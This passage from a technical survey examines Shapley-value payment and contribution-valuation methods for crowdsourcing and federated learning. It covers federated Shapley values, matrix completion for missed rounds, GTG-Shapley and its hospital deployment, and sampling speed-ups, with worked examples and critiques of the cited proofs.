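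All this assumes that submitting data costs the workers nothing. Zhang and colleagues prove that if it does cost something, no payment rule can always cover every worker's costs and stay within the value of the data. For example, if the full dataset is worth 100 and each worker spends at least 1 on submitting, the costs exceed the value once 101 workers take part. The proof depends on the strict requirement that even workers with redundant photos break even. Those workers could stay away, but only if they knew that somebody closer to the requester had the same photos.

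Zhang and colleagues also ran a simulation with 15 workers. Collecting from the whole network brought in more data than asking only the requester's contacts, and Shapley-based pay cost less than fixed pay for the same amount of data. But the simulated workers all pass on the invitation whatever the payment rule, so the results are not evidence that the payments would make people recruit. The simulation also pays workers the full layered value plus a referral payment, while the budget proof allows at most half. At those settings, payments can reach 110% of the value of the data under the proof's algebra.

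### Effort when nobody can check the answer

Chen, Huang and Huang (2023), in *Information Elicitation from Decentralized Crowd Without Verification*, study two people who must give a joint answer to a question such as whether a painting is genuine. Each can either guess and be right with probability 1/2, or make an effort at a cost c and be right with probability a. If their answers differ, a coin flip decides. The joint answer is right with probability 1/2 if neither makes an effort, (2a + 1)/4 if one does, and a if both do. One person, H, values a right answer more than the other, L.

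No platform pays the two workers. Before they start, each can put a fixed sum D into a pool, which they divide by a rule they know in advance. Under equal allocation, each gets half. Under output agreement, they split the pool if their answers match and get nothing if they don't. Under Shapley allocation, each gets a share in proportion to their Shapley value, with the accuracy of the joint answer as the utility function.

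In Chen and colleagues' numerical example, a is 0.8, and a right answer is worth 2 to H and 1 to L. Each member who works raises the chance of a right answer by 0.15, which is worth 0.30 to H and 0.15 to L. If effort costs 0.18, H works without a pool and L does not, although L's effort would be worth 0.45 to the two members together. The table gives each member's expected share of the pool and the pool sizes at which both work.

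| | Equal | Output agreement | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither works | 50% each | 25% each | 50% each |
| Only one works | 50% each | 25% each | 73% to the one who works, 27% to the other |
| Both work | 50% each | 34% each | 50% each |
| Total payout | Whole pool | Whole pool or nothing | Whole pool |
| Pool sizes at which both work | None | 0.33 to 0.45 | 0.13 to 0.60 |

L needs an extra 0.03 to make the effort worthwhile. Equal allocation gives L half of the pool whether or not L works, so it can't provide this incentive, and nobody funds the pool. Under output agreement, working raises L's share by 9% of the pool, so the pool must be at least 0.33. H gains 0.30 from L's effort and will fund the pool as long as it loses less than that, which limits the pool to 0.45. Shapley allocation raises L's share by 23% of the pool and returns half of the pool to H, so the minimum pool is smaller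 and the maximum is larger.

All three rules are individually rational, which here means that nobody gets a negative payoff, since anyone can contribute no money and no effort. Equal and Shapley allocation also balance the budget. Output agreement balances it only weakly, because nobody receives the pool when the answers differ.

Chen and colleagues prove that Shapley allocation does at least as well as output agreement, which does at least as well as equal allocation, in both accuracy and total payoff. The proof requires H to value a right answer sufficiently more than L does, by a factor above 1.86 when a = 0.8 and above 3 when accuracy is perfect. The three rules often tie. For example, both members work under every rule if effort costs 0.10, and neither works under any rule if it costs 0.40, although either member's effort would still be worth 0.45 to the pair.

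The comparison also favours the Shapley value because Shapley allocation uses more information. Output agreement needs only the two answers, while Shapley allocation requires the members to see who made an effort. Chen and colleagues consider this common in small teams, but it is much less plausible among strangers on a crowdsourcing platform. If effort is visible, the members could also pay for it directly.

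Even then, the idle member, L, gets 27% of the pool. H alone would be right 80% of the time, and adding L's guess lowers the pair's accuracy to 65%. L still earns a share because the calculation gives an empty team an accuracy of 0, so L's coin flip alone counts as a contribution of 0.5.

### Dividing the value between platform and crowd

In both of these models, only the workers share the reward. In *Fair Allocation in Crowd-Sourced Systems*, Assif P K, Kennedy and Saniee (2023) also count the platform, which they call the founder, as a participant. A coalition of the founder and s members of the crowd is worth f(s), and any coalition without the founder is worth nothing.

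The Shapley value is easy to work out here. In a random order of arrival, the founder is equally likely to find 0, 1, 2 or any other number of crowd members up to n already present, and adds f of that number. So

φ(founder) = [ f(0) + f(1) + … + f(n) ] / (n + 1)

and the crowd members split the rest equally. If f(s) is proportional to sᵏ and the crowd is large, the founder gets 1/(k + 1) of the total and the crowd gets k/(k + 1). When value grows in proportion to the crowd, k is 1 and the crowd gets half. Under Metcalfe's law, which holds that a network's value grows with the square of its membership, k is 2 and the crowd gets two thirds.

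The crowd's guaranteed half of the value depends on k being at least 1, meaning that each new member adds at least as much as the one before. Assif P K and colleagues leave out saturation because, they say, more participants always mean more total value. But the noise map's total value also rises with more users, even though each one adds less than the last. If we count the noise platform as a founder, with equal reputations and n₀ = 10, the crowd would get 40% of the value with ten users and 11% with 200.

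Assuming that the founder is indispensable, by contrast, lowers the crowd's share. If value grows in proportion to the crowd and either of two interchangeable platforms could run the service, a crowd member adds value unless they arrive before both platforms. This happens in a third of all orders, so the crowd's share rises from half with one platform to two thirds with two.

If v is profit instead of revenue, and costs grow in proportion to the crowd, the formula deducts half of the costs from the founder's payment and half from the crowd's. Under Metcalfe's law, a founder would get a third of a revenue of 10,000. With costs of 4,000, the founder's share of the profit falls to 22%, even if almost all the costs are for the founder's own infrastructure.

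Assif P K and colleagues cite payments by three companies as evidence. Spotify paid about two thirds of its 2021 revenue to audio contributors. YouTube paid its creators $30 billion over three years, about 55% of its revenue, or 68% by another estimate. Pandora paid 70% to artists and publishers, but only about 40% went to artists and record labels. These figures are weak support for the model because they come from companies that already pay for content, while Assif P K and colleagues also say that many platforms pay their crowds little or nothing.

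The journal version of *Fair Allocation in Crowd-Sourced Systems* (2023) adds that labour receives 50–70% of national income and suggests that the model may explain why. But the model rules out economists' usual assumption that each extra worker adds less output when capital is fixed.

### Fair shares and good incentives

The four Shapley axioms apply to a fixed set of participants and a fixed utility function v. Recruiting someone changes the set, effort changes what coalitions produce, and costs count only if v subtracts them. The axioms do not address whether the payments lead people to do what is best for the group.

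Shapley payments can make people work too much. Suppose one worker produces something worth 10, two together produce 12, and working costs each of them 5. The net gain is highest, at 5, when only one works. But the second worker would be paid the average of 10 and 2, which is 6, and so works too, reducing the net gain to 2.

Alkarmi, Chen and Liu (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design*. They examine the payment scheme that Murhekar, Song and colleagues (2025) designed in *You Get What You Give* to stop free riding in federated learning. Under this scheme, a client's benefit from the shared model plus its payment, which can be negative, equals its Shapley value. If extra data bring diminishing returns and every client contributes some but not all of its data, at least one client contributes more than is best for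 the group. This happens because extra data help small coalitions more than the full group, and the Shapley value averages over both. Some clients may also do better by training alone, for instance if their data help few others but they benefit a lot from the shared model.

When participants reinforce one another, they may do too little instead. If one worker alone produces 1 and both together still produce 12, it is stable for both to work, but also for neither to work, because a worker who starts alone loses 4. *A Free and Fair Economy* (2021) proves that teamwork under Shapley pay always has at least one stable outcome, though some or all workers may be idle in it.

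The organiser may also see only the joint result, for example when privacy tools hide each person's contribution. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a 1982 theorem about this case by the economist Bengt Holmström. When effort is hidden and payments must add up to the whole output, generally no sharing rule produces the best level of effort. The Shapley value's efficiency axiom requires payments to add up in this way.

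Alkarmi and colleagues adapt an older mechanism in which participants propose contributions and prices for one another's data. It leads to the best total outcome, and nobody does worse than by training alone as long as no client's data harm the others. But it does not preserve the fair division given by the Shapley value. In one example with three clients, one got 80% of their Shapley value and another 139%. Such differences could matter to real workers, since d'Eon, Goh and colleagues (2019) found in *Paying Crowd Workers for Collaborative Work* that workers notice unfair payments within a group and that fair pay and motivation are closely related. Models in which people respond only to the amount they receive leave out this effect.

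## Valuing clients round by round in federated learning

Computing the retrained Shapley value requires a training run for every coalition, and in federated learning the clients have to do that training. Each of the ten hospitals belongs to 512 of the 1,024 coalitions, so it would have to help train 512 models to be paid for its contribution to one. This is infeasible with phones, because a phone that took part yesterday may be switched off today.

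The standard formula also leaves out the order in which clients take part, since it bases a coalition's worth only on who is in it. Wang and colleagues consider this reasonable when all the data are in one place, because the trainer usually shuffles them first. In federated learning, the server picks different clients in different rounds, and training usually takes smaller steps towards the end so that the model settles. The same X-rays may therefore change the model more in round 2 than in round 20.

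### Rebuilding models from stored updates

Song, Tong and Wei (2019), in *Profit Allocation for Federated Learning*, avoided the retraining by reusing the updates that clients already send. In one-round reconstruction, one of their two methods as Zeng and colleagues describe them, the server stores every client's updates while the real model trains. Afterwards, with no extra work from the clients, it rebuilds the model of any coalition from the members' updates alone, tests the rebuilt models and computes an ordinary Shapley value from the results.

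However, a rebuilt model can be far from the one a group of hospitals would have trained by themselves. In round 5, hospital 4 computes its update from a shared model that all ten hospitals have built. If hospitals 4 and 7 had trained by themselves, their model would have been different by then, and so would hospital 4's update. *Contributions Estimation in Federated Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) leaves the method out of its benchmark because this error can build up over many rounds.

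Song and colleagues' other method computes a separate Shapley value in every round. The server rebuilds a model for each coalition by adding that coalition's updates to the actual shared model. Because the Shapley value is additive, the server can then sum the values over the rounds. Every rebuilt model is one step away from a model that really existed, so errors don't accumulate in the same way. The summed value measures what a client added to this particular training run, whereas the retrained value depends on what each coalition would have achieved by training alone.

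### The federated Shapley value

Wang and colleagues turned the round-by-round idea into a definition with a theorem behind it. Their name for it is the federated Shapley value, and it is the standard form of the round-based Shapley value. Suppose that the server selects a set Iₜ of m clients in round t. Write Hₜ for the sequence of everything that happened in earlier rounds, and v(Hₜ + S) for the utility of the model after those rounds plus one more update from the clients in S. The value of client i in round t is

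sₜ(i) = Σ over all coalitions S of Iₜ without i of [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ v(Hₜ + (S ∪ {i})) − v(Hₜ + S) ]

if the server selected client i in that round, and 0 otherwise. The client's final value is the sum over all T rounds:

s(i) = s₁(i) + s₂(i) + … + s_T(i)

The first formula is the ordinary Shapley formula with two changes. The coalitions contain only the clients in the current round, and the starting point is the current model instead of an untrained one. If training lasts one round and every client takes part, the federated value equals the Shapley value computed by retraining.

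Wang and colleagues prove that this rule is the only one with the following properties:

- The values in a round add up to the change in utility in that round, v(Hₜ + Iₜ) − v(Hₜ).
- Two clients in the same round get the same value for it if they add the same amount to every coalition of the other clients in that round.
- A client who adds nothing to any coalition in a round gets nothing for that round.
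- Values under two utility functions add up to the value under their sum.

The proof applies Shapley's theorem to each round separately. When we sum the first property over all rounds, the terms for the intermediate models cancel, so the clients divide the whole improvement from the first model to the last. If a round makes the model worse, the values for that round sum to a negative number, and the clients in it share the loss.

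Valuing clients round by round satisfies only a weaker form of symmetry, which compares clients within one round and does not restrict the pay of two clients who never take part in the same round.

To compute the values exactly, the server needs to test 2ᵐ models per round, or T × 2ᵐ over T rounds. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits, the server picked 10 of 100 clients in each of 25 rounds. That makes 25,600 tests, which would take about seven hours at one second each. The retrained value would require a training run for each of 2¹⁰⁰ coalitions. Wang and colleagues also give sampling methods that reduce the number of tests when many clients take part in each round.

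Chen and colleagues found that, with eight clients, the round-based value was much faster to compute than the value based on retraining, because it needs only one training run. It still took longer than training and scoring each client's own model, because it requires many tests in every round.

### Finding bad data

Wang and colleagues tested the federated value on two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs). In one split of MNIST, each client got a random sample of all ten digits. In the other, each client held only about two different digits, which is closer to hospitals with different kinds of patients. They compared the federated value with a federated version of the leave-one-out score, which removes one client from each round and adds up the differences.

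In the first experiment, Wang and colleagues gave 20 of the 100 clients some wrong labels, 10% of the labels for the digits and 3% for the photographs. They then inspected clients from the lowest score upwards and measured how quickly they found the ones with wrong labels. The federated Shapley value and the leave-one-out score did about equally well when the clients had similar data, but the federated Shapley value did better when their data differed. They suggest that leave-one-out scores struggle in the second case because they compare only the full group with the group minus one client. Models trained on two digits are already poor at the other eight, so a few wrong labels are hard to notice in that comparison.

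In the second experiment, an attacker controlled 30% of the clients and tried to make the model misclassify certain images, such as photographs with vertically striped walls in the background. The federated value was better than the leave-one-out score at identifying the attacker's clients. Such attacks are hard to detect with any score based on test accuracy, because the attacker tries to keep the model accurate on ordinary images. A test set without the targeted images can reveal the attack only through its side effects. When the clients had different data, some honest ones also scored low, which made the attacker's clients harder to identify.

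Wang and colleagues report another problem in both experiments. A model improves quickly at first and slowly later, and the values in a round add up to the improvement in that round, so clients in early rounds share much more than clients in late rounds. Dividing the values in each round by their overall size made it much easier to find both the wrong labels and the attackers. But the rescaled values no longer add up to the total improvement, and they are no longer additive. They may be better for catching bad clients, but there is a reason to keep the original values when dividing a profit.

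In the third experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a model, scored the clients, and trained it again with the same selections but without the lowest-scoring clients in each round. If the scores are good, accuracy should stay high as the server drops more clients. The federated value beat both leave-one-out and random dropping when the clients had similar digits. When they had different digits, it still beat random dropping, but leave-one-out did better when the server dropped only a few clients. Both scores did worse on the photographs. Wang and colleagues suspect that the photographs repeat each other less than the digits do, so dropping any client loses useful information.

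They also noticed that clients the server selected throughout training tended to have higher values, while those it selected only a few times were more likely to have negative ones. They suspect this bias hurt the results for clients with different data.

### Identical data, unequal pay

A small example shows how this bias affects payments. Hospitals A and B hold the same X-rays, and C holds different ones. Half of the test X-rays show the disease, so an untrained model is right 50% of the time. The server selects A and C in round 1, and B and C in round 2. The table gives the accuracy of each model the server can build.

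| | Before the round | With A or B only | With C only | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 (A and C) | 50% | 70% | 66% | 80% |
| Round 2 (B and C) | 80% | 84% | 83% | 86% |

In round 1, A adds 20 points when it comes first and 14 when it comes after C, so its value is the average, 17. C adds 16 when it comes first and 10 when it comes after A, so its value is 13. In round 2, B adds 4 points when it comes first and 3 when it comes after C, so its value is 3.5. C adds 3 when it comes first and 2 when it comes after B, so its value is 2.5.

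| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| Hospital B | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Hospital C | 13 | 2.5 | 15.5 |

The total is 36 points, exactly the improvement from 50% to 86%. But A gets almost five times as much as B for the same X-rays, only because the server picked A first. If it had picked B first, their payments would have been reversed.

A and B would get the same on average over many random selections. Fan, Fang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Improving Fairness for Data Valuation in Horizontal Federated Learning* that this doesn't help either hospital, because the training happens only once. They gave two of ten clients identical sets of handwritten digits, trained for ten rounds with three clients in each, and repeated the experiment 50 times. In 65% of the runs, one of these two clients got less than half as much as the other.

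The gap arises whenever the server selects one twin without the other, which happens in 47% of rounds if it selects three clients out of ten. Differences in luck can even out over more rounds, but the early rounds are worth the most and a client has few chances to be selected for them.

### Filling in the missing rounds

To fix this, Fan and colleagues estimate what each client would have added in the rounds it missed. Their estimates can be understood through a table with a row for every round and a column for every coalition of clients, where each entry is the improvement that the coalition's updates would have brought in that round. With the complete table, the server could compute a Shapley value over all the clients in every round, and identical clients would get identical pay. But for each round, the server knows only the entries for coalitions of the clients it selected.

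Suppose now that all three hospitals take part in round 1. Assume that A and B together do no better than either alone, so the model again reaches 80%. In round 2 the server selects B and C, as before.

| Improvement in points | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 20 | 20 | 16 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Round 2 | ? | 4 | 3 | ? | ? | 6 | ? |

The round-based value gives A 9 points, B 12.5 and C 14.5, because A gets nothing for round 2. But each known number in the second row is about a fifth of the one above it. If the server fills the gaps with a fifth of the first row, A's missing entry becomes 4, the same as B's. A and B then get 10.8 each and C gets 14.3.

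Fan and colleagues use a more general version of this trick, low-rank matrix completion, which recommender systems use to predict how a person would rate films they haven't seen. The method gives every round and every coalition a short list of numbers. To estimate the table entry for a particular round and coalition, it multiplies their two lists item by item and adds the products. An optimiser chooses lists that closely reproduce the known entries, with a penalty on large numbers in the lists, and the same lists are then used to estimate the missing entries.

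This works only if a few patterns explain most of the table. That seems likely because clients with similar data bring similar improvements, so many columns look alike, and the shared model changes little from one round to the next, so neighbouring rows look alike. Fan and colleagues prove that for a class of well-behaved models, such as logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, the number of patterns needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds and does not depend on the number of clients. The proof does not cover neural networks, but they computed complete tables for those with ten clients and 100 rounds and found that a few patterns did explain most of the variation.

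The server also needs at least one known entry in every column, since it cannot estimate anything about a coalition it has never observed. Fan and colleagues therefore require one round in which all clients take part. With 100 clients and 10 per round, that round uses as much communication as ten ordinary rounds. The full table would have 2¹⁰⁰ columns, so they sample random orders of arrival and keep only the coalitions that occur in them.

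They prove that identical clients get equal values if the completed table is exactly right, and nearly equal values if it is nearly right. If δ is the largest total error in any column, their theorem limits the difference between two identical clients' values to 4δ/n for n clients, but the proof seems to contain a slip. The weights in the Shapley formula add up to 1, so averaging over coalitions does not shrink the error by a factor of n. The argument supports only a limit of 4δ, which does not get tighter as more clients join.

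In the experiments, twins got more similar pay from the completed values than from the round-based ones on all four datasets. The completed values also ranked ten clients more accurately by how much noise Fan and colleagues had added to their data, and this ranking was close to the one from the complete table. When 10 of 100 clients had wrong labels, the completed values were usually better at identifying them, though both methods improved as the server selected more clients per round. When the server selected 30% of the clients in each round, the completed values took roughly three times as long to compute as the round-based ones.

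The completed values add up to an estimate of what the improvement would have been if every client had taken part in every round, rather than to the actual improvement. This doesn't matter to Fan and colleagues, who care only about how clients compare with each other, but an organiser with a fixed budget would have to rescale the payments.

Whether a client should earn anything for a missed round depends on why it was absent. Fan and colleagues assume that every client is willing to take part in every round and that the server leaves some out only to save communication. Paying A for round 2 seems fair under that assumption, but less fair if A missed the round because its computers were switched off.

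### How close the values come to retraining

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues compared the round-based value with the retrained value for nine clients, few enough that they could train a model for each of the 512 coalitions. They used three medical image datasets and CIFAR10, and gave the clients different mixtures of classes. The table gives the rank correlation between the two values after ten rounds, averaged over ten runs.

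| Dataset | Round-based value | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 (skin lesions) | 0.990 | 0.741 |
| Brain-MRI (brain scans) | 0.982 | 0.517 |
| PatchChameleon (tissue samples) | 0.966 | 0.749 |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 0.996 | 0.483 |

Payments depend on the size of the scores as well as their order, so Jaramillo Velez and colleagues also put the scores on a common scale and measured their distance from the retrained values. The round-based values were between 0.02 and 0.19 away, and the leave-one-out scores between 1.4 and 1.9. The round-based value therefore seems to be a very good substitute for a small group of organisations with different data. But all nine clients took part in every round, so the experiment does not cover the problem that Fan and colleagues found.

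Chen and colleagues got less encouraging results with eight clients and four tabular datasets, including census records and bank marketing data. They removed clients one by one, starting with the highest score, and measured the accuracy of a model trained by the remaining clients. The better a score identifies the top contributors, the faster accuracy should fall. When clients differed only in how much data they had, accuracy fell more slowly with round-based values than with values computed by retraining. When clients had different mixtures of classes, the round-based values did moderately well. Chen and colleagues conclude that methods that reuse updates are limited in their ability to find the most valuable clients, because the shared model's performance may not reflect what a coalition would achieve by training alone.

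This test favours the retrained value, which is computed from the accuracies of the same kind of separately trained models. It is still the right test for an organiser who wants to know which clients' loss would harm the model most. The two studies may also disagree because clients who differ only in the amount of data are harder to tell apart. Their updates move the model in much the same direction, and a single round may show little difference between a client with 2,000 records and one with 4,000.

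### Different columns about the same people

So far every client has had the same kind of data about different people, but in vertical federated learning the clients have different data about the same people. A bank may know their incomes, an insurer their claims and a shop their purchases, while the server has the record of which of them failed to repay a loan. Each client keeps its own part of the model and uses it to turn its data about each person into an embedding, which in the simplest models is a single number. The clients send their embeddings to the server, which adds them up for each person to make a prediction.

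The server cannot build a coalition's model by averaging the members' models here, because it never receives them and each covers different columns. Fan, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Fair and Efficient Contribution Valuation for Vertical Federated Learning*, solve this by using old embeddings for the clients outside the coalition. At regular points in the training, the worth of coalition S is

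vₜ(S) = (loss with everybody's old embeddings) − (loss with new embeddings from S and old ones from the rest)

Suppose that for one person the bank's embedding has gone from 0.5 to 0.9 since the last point, and the insurer's from −0.2 to 0.1. The sum was 0.3, and it becomes 0.7 with only the bank's new embedding, 0.6 with only the insurer's, and 1.0 with both. The server computes a loss for each sum by comparing it with what the person did, then averages the losses over all the people. It uses these averages to compute the Shapley values at each point, then averages those values over the points. The result satisfies all four axioms for the average utility and requires no retraining.

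Missing entries are a problem here too. All the clients take part in each step, but they send embeddings for only a small batch of people. Fan and colleagues again fill the gaps by matrix completion, with one table per client that has a row for each step and a column for each person. If the model is linear and the insurer holds five columns of data, its table can be built from at most five patterns.

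In another version of the training, clients send embeddings as fast as they can, without waiting for each other. The server can then compute the values without filling any gaps. A client with faster computers updates more embeddings and can earn more, so the payment reflects computing power as well as data quality. Fan and colleagues regard this as an advantage because computing power is also a contribution.

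### What the server has to see

All the round-based versions for clients with the same kind of data assume that the server sees each client's update and holds a test set. Wang and colleagues describe federated learning in general as having the coordinator collect only an aggregate of the updates, but their algorithm takes every selected client's update as an input. The claim that the method needs no extra communication depends on the server already having these updates. The method therefore doesn't work with secure aggregation, where the server needs cryptographic methods or a different score to value clients.

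What counts as an improvement depends on the test set, and Chen and colleagues note that a good one is often hard to get. As a substitute, they tried measuring how closely the direction of a coalition's update matched that of all the clients' combined update. This worked well when all the clients were honest. When two clients flipped 80% of their labels, neither this measure nor any other they tried could fully replace accuracy on a test set.

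The vertical version needs no separate test set because it measures the loss on the people the clients have in common. But the server must hold the labels and see every client's embeddings, which in the simplest models are one number per client per person.

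## Reducing the number of models to be tested

With ten hospitals, the round-based value still requires 1,024 model tests in every round. In *GTG-Shapley*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) timed this calculation for ten clients and found that testing models took about 98.5% of the time. Their method of the same name reduces the number of tests, and later researchers have often used it as a baseline.

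### Stopping early

Like Wang and colleagues, Liu and colleagues found that some rounds improve the model much more than others. They saw a similar pattern within a round, where the first client to arrive adds most of the improvement and the last ones add very little. The server can therefore skip many tests without changing the averages much.

As before, it builds the coalition models from the clients' updates, but it now weights each update by the size of the client's data. If the round starts from model M and client i's training changes it by Δᵢ, the model for coalition S is

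M_S = M + Σ over i in S of (|Dᵢ| / |D_S|) × Δᵢ

where |Dᵢ| is the number of training examples client i holds and |D_S| is the total for the coalition. The server then values the clients in four steps:

1. It tests the model from before the round, which scores v₀, and the model from after it, which scores v_N. If the two differ by no more than a threshold, every client gets 0 for the round.
2. Otherwise it estimates the values from random orders of arrival, testing the model after each client's update.
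3. Once a model's score is close enough to v_N, by a separate threshold, it stops testing. Clients who have not yet arrived get 0 for this order.
4. It draws new orders until the averages hardly change.

Suppose a round raises accuracy from 60% to 70%, and the server stops testing an order when less than half a point of the gain is left. Hospital 4 comes first and brings the model to 67%, hospital 7 brings it to 69.2%, and hospital 1 to 69.7%. Only 0.3 points remain, so the server stops after three tests. For this order, hospital 4 gets 7 points, hospital 7 gets 2.2 and hospital 1 gets 0.5. The other seven get nothing here and earn credit in orders where they come earlier.

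So it matters which hospital comes first. If the server draws ten orders at random, a given hospital has a 35% chance of never coming first. GTG-Shapley therefore rotates the clients through the leading positions in a fixed cycle and fills the remaining positions at random. If only the first position rotates, each of the ten hospitals comes first once in every ten orders. This doesn't bias the average, because each hospital comes first in a tenth of all possible orders.

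Because of the thresholds, the payments may not quite add up to the total improvement. A more serious problem is that the thresholds apply only to totals. If one hospital's update raises accuracy by three points and another's lowers it by three, the round leaves accuracy unchanged, and both hospitals get 0 for it.

### The 2021 experiments

Liu and colleagues tested GTG-Shapley on handwritten digits, divided among ten clients in five ways. The clients had the same mix of digits, different mixes, different amounts of data, wrong labels, or noisy images. In the last two cases, the worst clients had errors in 20% of their data. GTG-Shapley was the fastest method in every case. Its distance from the Shapley values computed by retraining was below 0.01 in every case except the one with different mixes of digits.

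*Contribution-Aware Federated Learning for Smart Healthcare* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives results for ten clients on the same digits. The table shows times as multiples of GTG-Shapley's and error as the distance from the values obtained by retraining.

| Method | Time, similar data | Error, similar data | Time, different data | Error, different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain every coalition | 90 | 0 | 76 | 0 |
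| Retrain along random orders, stopping early | 32 | 0.021 | 30 | 0.043 |
| Test every coalition in every round | 15 | 0.0045 | 10 | 0.0071 |
| Same, but skip late rounds | 7.4 | 0.0044 | 8.8 | 0.0054 |
| GTG-Shapley | 1 | 0.0037 | 1 | 0.0048 |

Since tests take up nearly all the time, these ratios suggest that GTG-Shapley needed roughly 70 to 100 tests a round instead of 1,024.

GTG-Shapley also had slightly smaller errors than testing every coalition, even though it only estimates what that method computes exactly. The difference must come from chance, or from skipping rounds whose tiny gains and losses were mostly noise.

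Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Rotating the leading positions improved accuracy in all five cases. Skipping whole rounds made the calculation 17% faster in one case and up to three times faster in another. They also tried adding up each client's updates over the whole training and valuing the clients once at the end. This was usually faster but gave the least accurate scores, probably for the same reason that Song and colleagues' one-round reconstruction has problems.

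### Eight hospitals in China

The 2022 paper is mainly about CAreFL, a system that uses GTG-Shapley. Yidu Cloud, a Chinese health-technology company, put it into service in March 2021, and eight medical institutions in China have trained models with it. One model predicts whether acute leukaemia will return after a stem-cell transplant, another predicts which patients will have a positive prostate biopsy, and a third predicts which pneumonia patients will need intensive care or die.

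A separate evaluation server decides which coalitions to test. It sees only the test results and disguised identifiers for the hospitals, while the training server holds the updates and builds the models. After scoring the hospitals, the evaluation server reports which coalition's model did best. The training server sends this model, instead of the average of everybody's updates, to all the hospitals for the next round.

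Accuracy rose by 2.62% on average, and by 1.00% to 3.41% for individual models, compared with Yidu Cloud's previous system, which always averaged all the updates. This gain comes from leaving some updates out, which requires only the test results, not the Shapley values. The gain may also be overstated, because the server picks the best of many models by their test scores, so the best score is partly luck, and Liu and colleagues do not mention a separate set of patients for measuring the final accuracy.

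Nobody was paid based on the scores. Liu and colleagues begin with the example of a pharmaceutical company that has to compensate hospitals fairly, but they leave pricing by contribution to future work. Administrators see the scores on a dashboard, and the system turns them into reputations that help people choose participants for new projects. A hospital gets a good mark for a round if its score is above that round's average and a bad mark otherwise, so some hospitals get bad marks even when all of them supply good data.

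The companies strongly preferred a scoring method with well-established principles, because the hospitals would see the results. But the scores would need adjusting before anyone could use them to divide money, because they are shares of the improvement in the model that combines everybody's updates, whereas the hospitals receive the best coalition's model.

### Why few clients leave little to skip

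In this system, GTG-Shapley was 2.84 times faster than testing every coalition, compared with 10 to 15 times in the laboratory. The models and data differed, but the smaller number of clients probably explains part of the gap. If any three clients are enough to bring the model within the threshold, the server never needs to test a coalition of four or more, except the full group. The table shows how many different coalitions it may still have to test.

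| Clients | All coalitions | Up to three clients, plus the full group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 27 |
| 8 | 256 | 94 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 177 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,352 |

With five clients, stopping early saves at most five tests out of 32. With eight, it can reduce testing by a factor of about 2.7, close to what Liu and colleagues measured. Skipping whole rounds helps no matter how few clients there are.

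For such small groups, the server can shorten each test instead. *DPVS-Shapley* (Yin, Guo and Qin, 2024) leaves out most of the test examples that a trained model consistently gets right and assumes that the model would still get them right. It puts some back into each test in case the model has changed, preferring those about which the model was least confident. In the paper's trials on images, text and tables, the share of examples that a model classified correctly for 30 passes in a row ranged from about 30% to over 90%.

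This assumption is risky for small coalitions, since a model built from one client's update can be much worse than the shared model. In an experiment on photographs with five clients, Yin and colleagues therefore tested coalitions of one or two clients on all the examples. They included half of the easy examples for coalitions of three, and a tenth for larger ones. This kept every client's share of the total within 1.7 percentage points of its share under full testing, but reduced the time by only 6–13%. The reduction could not have been much more than a third, because 15 of the 31 non-empty coalitions were tested on all the examples and another 10 on half of the easy ones.

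Yin and colleagues also tried putting back only a tenth of the easy examples for every coalition, which saved 24–34%. The hard examples then counted for more, which they regard as an advantage because it separates good clients from bad ones more clearly. But when the clients had different mixes of classes, one client's share moved by about 20 percentage points, which amounts to a different payment rule. Leaving out test examples saves more when each prediction takes more computation, as it does on encrypted data.

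### Random coalitions instead of random orders

For larger groups, KhademSohi, Hemmati and colleagues (2025), in *Owen Sampling Accelerates Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning*, sample coalitions with a formula that the game theorist Guillermo Owen published in 1972. Imagine that every client arrives at a random moment between 0 and 1. A client who arrives at time q finds each of the others already there with probability q. If S_q is a coalition that includes each of the others with that probability, then

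φᵢ = ∫₀¹ E[ v(S_q ∪ {i}) − v(S_q) ] dq

where E stands for the average over random coalitions. The server picks a few equally spaced values of q up to 1, draws some coalitions for each, and averages the marginal contributions. As in GTG-Shapley, it stops adding clients when little improvement remains, but it spends the saved tests on new coalitions.

KhademSohi and colleagues call the estimate unbiased, but their proof requires the number of q values to grow without limit, and they used only two, 1/2 and 1. At q = 1 every other client is present, so half of the estimate is the leave-one-out score. For example, two hospitals with identical records might be worth 1 together. Each adds that value only if the other is absent, which has probability 1 − q. Averaging over all q gives the correct value of 1/2, but averaging over 1/2 and 1 gives only 1/4. Their printed algorithm differs slightly from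 the formula because it adds the selected clients one by one to an empty coalition. In this example it gives each hospital 0.44, which is closer but still too low.

The server also uses the scores to choose clients. In 10% of rounds it picks them at random. In the rest, it favours clients with high scores and gives a bonus to those it has rarely picked. The bonus is much smaller for clients whose last score was very low.

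The experiments used 100 clients, ten per round, and five image datasets, with very uneven mixes of classes. Every method used the same rule for choosing clients and had the same budget of four tests per client in each round, 40 in total. The paper reports accuracy up to 23% higher than that of competing methods, which must be a relative figure, since the largest gap in its results is under 14 percentage points. The average gain over ordinary sampling of random orders was about 0.9 points across the 30 settings. Choosing clients by their scores instead of at random added about 2.5 points.

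These results measure the model's accuracy. KhademSohi and colleagues did not compare the scores with exact Shapley values, so the experiments give no direct evidence that the payments would be accurate. Choosing clients by score could also widen the pay gap between two hospitals with the same X-rays, because the one the server happens to pick first becomes more likely to be picked again.

### Comparing updates without testing them

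The trajectory Shapley value requires no tests of coalition models. In each round the server trains the current model on its own labelled examples, for as many steps as a client would, and gets a reference update Δ_val. A coalition is worth more the closer the average of its members' updates, Δ_S, is to this reference:

v(S) = 1 / (1 + ‖Δ_S − Δ_val‖² / ‖Δ_val‖²)

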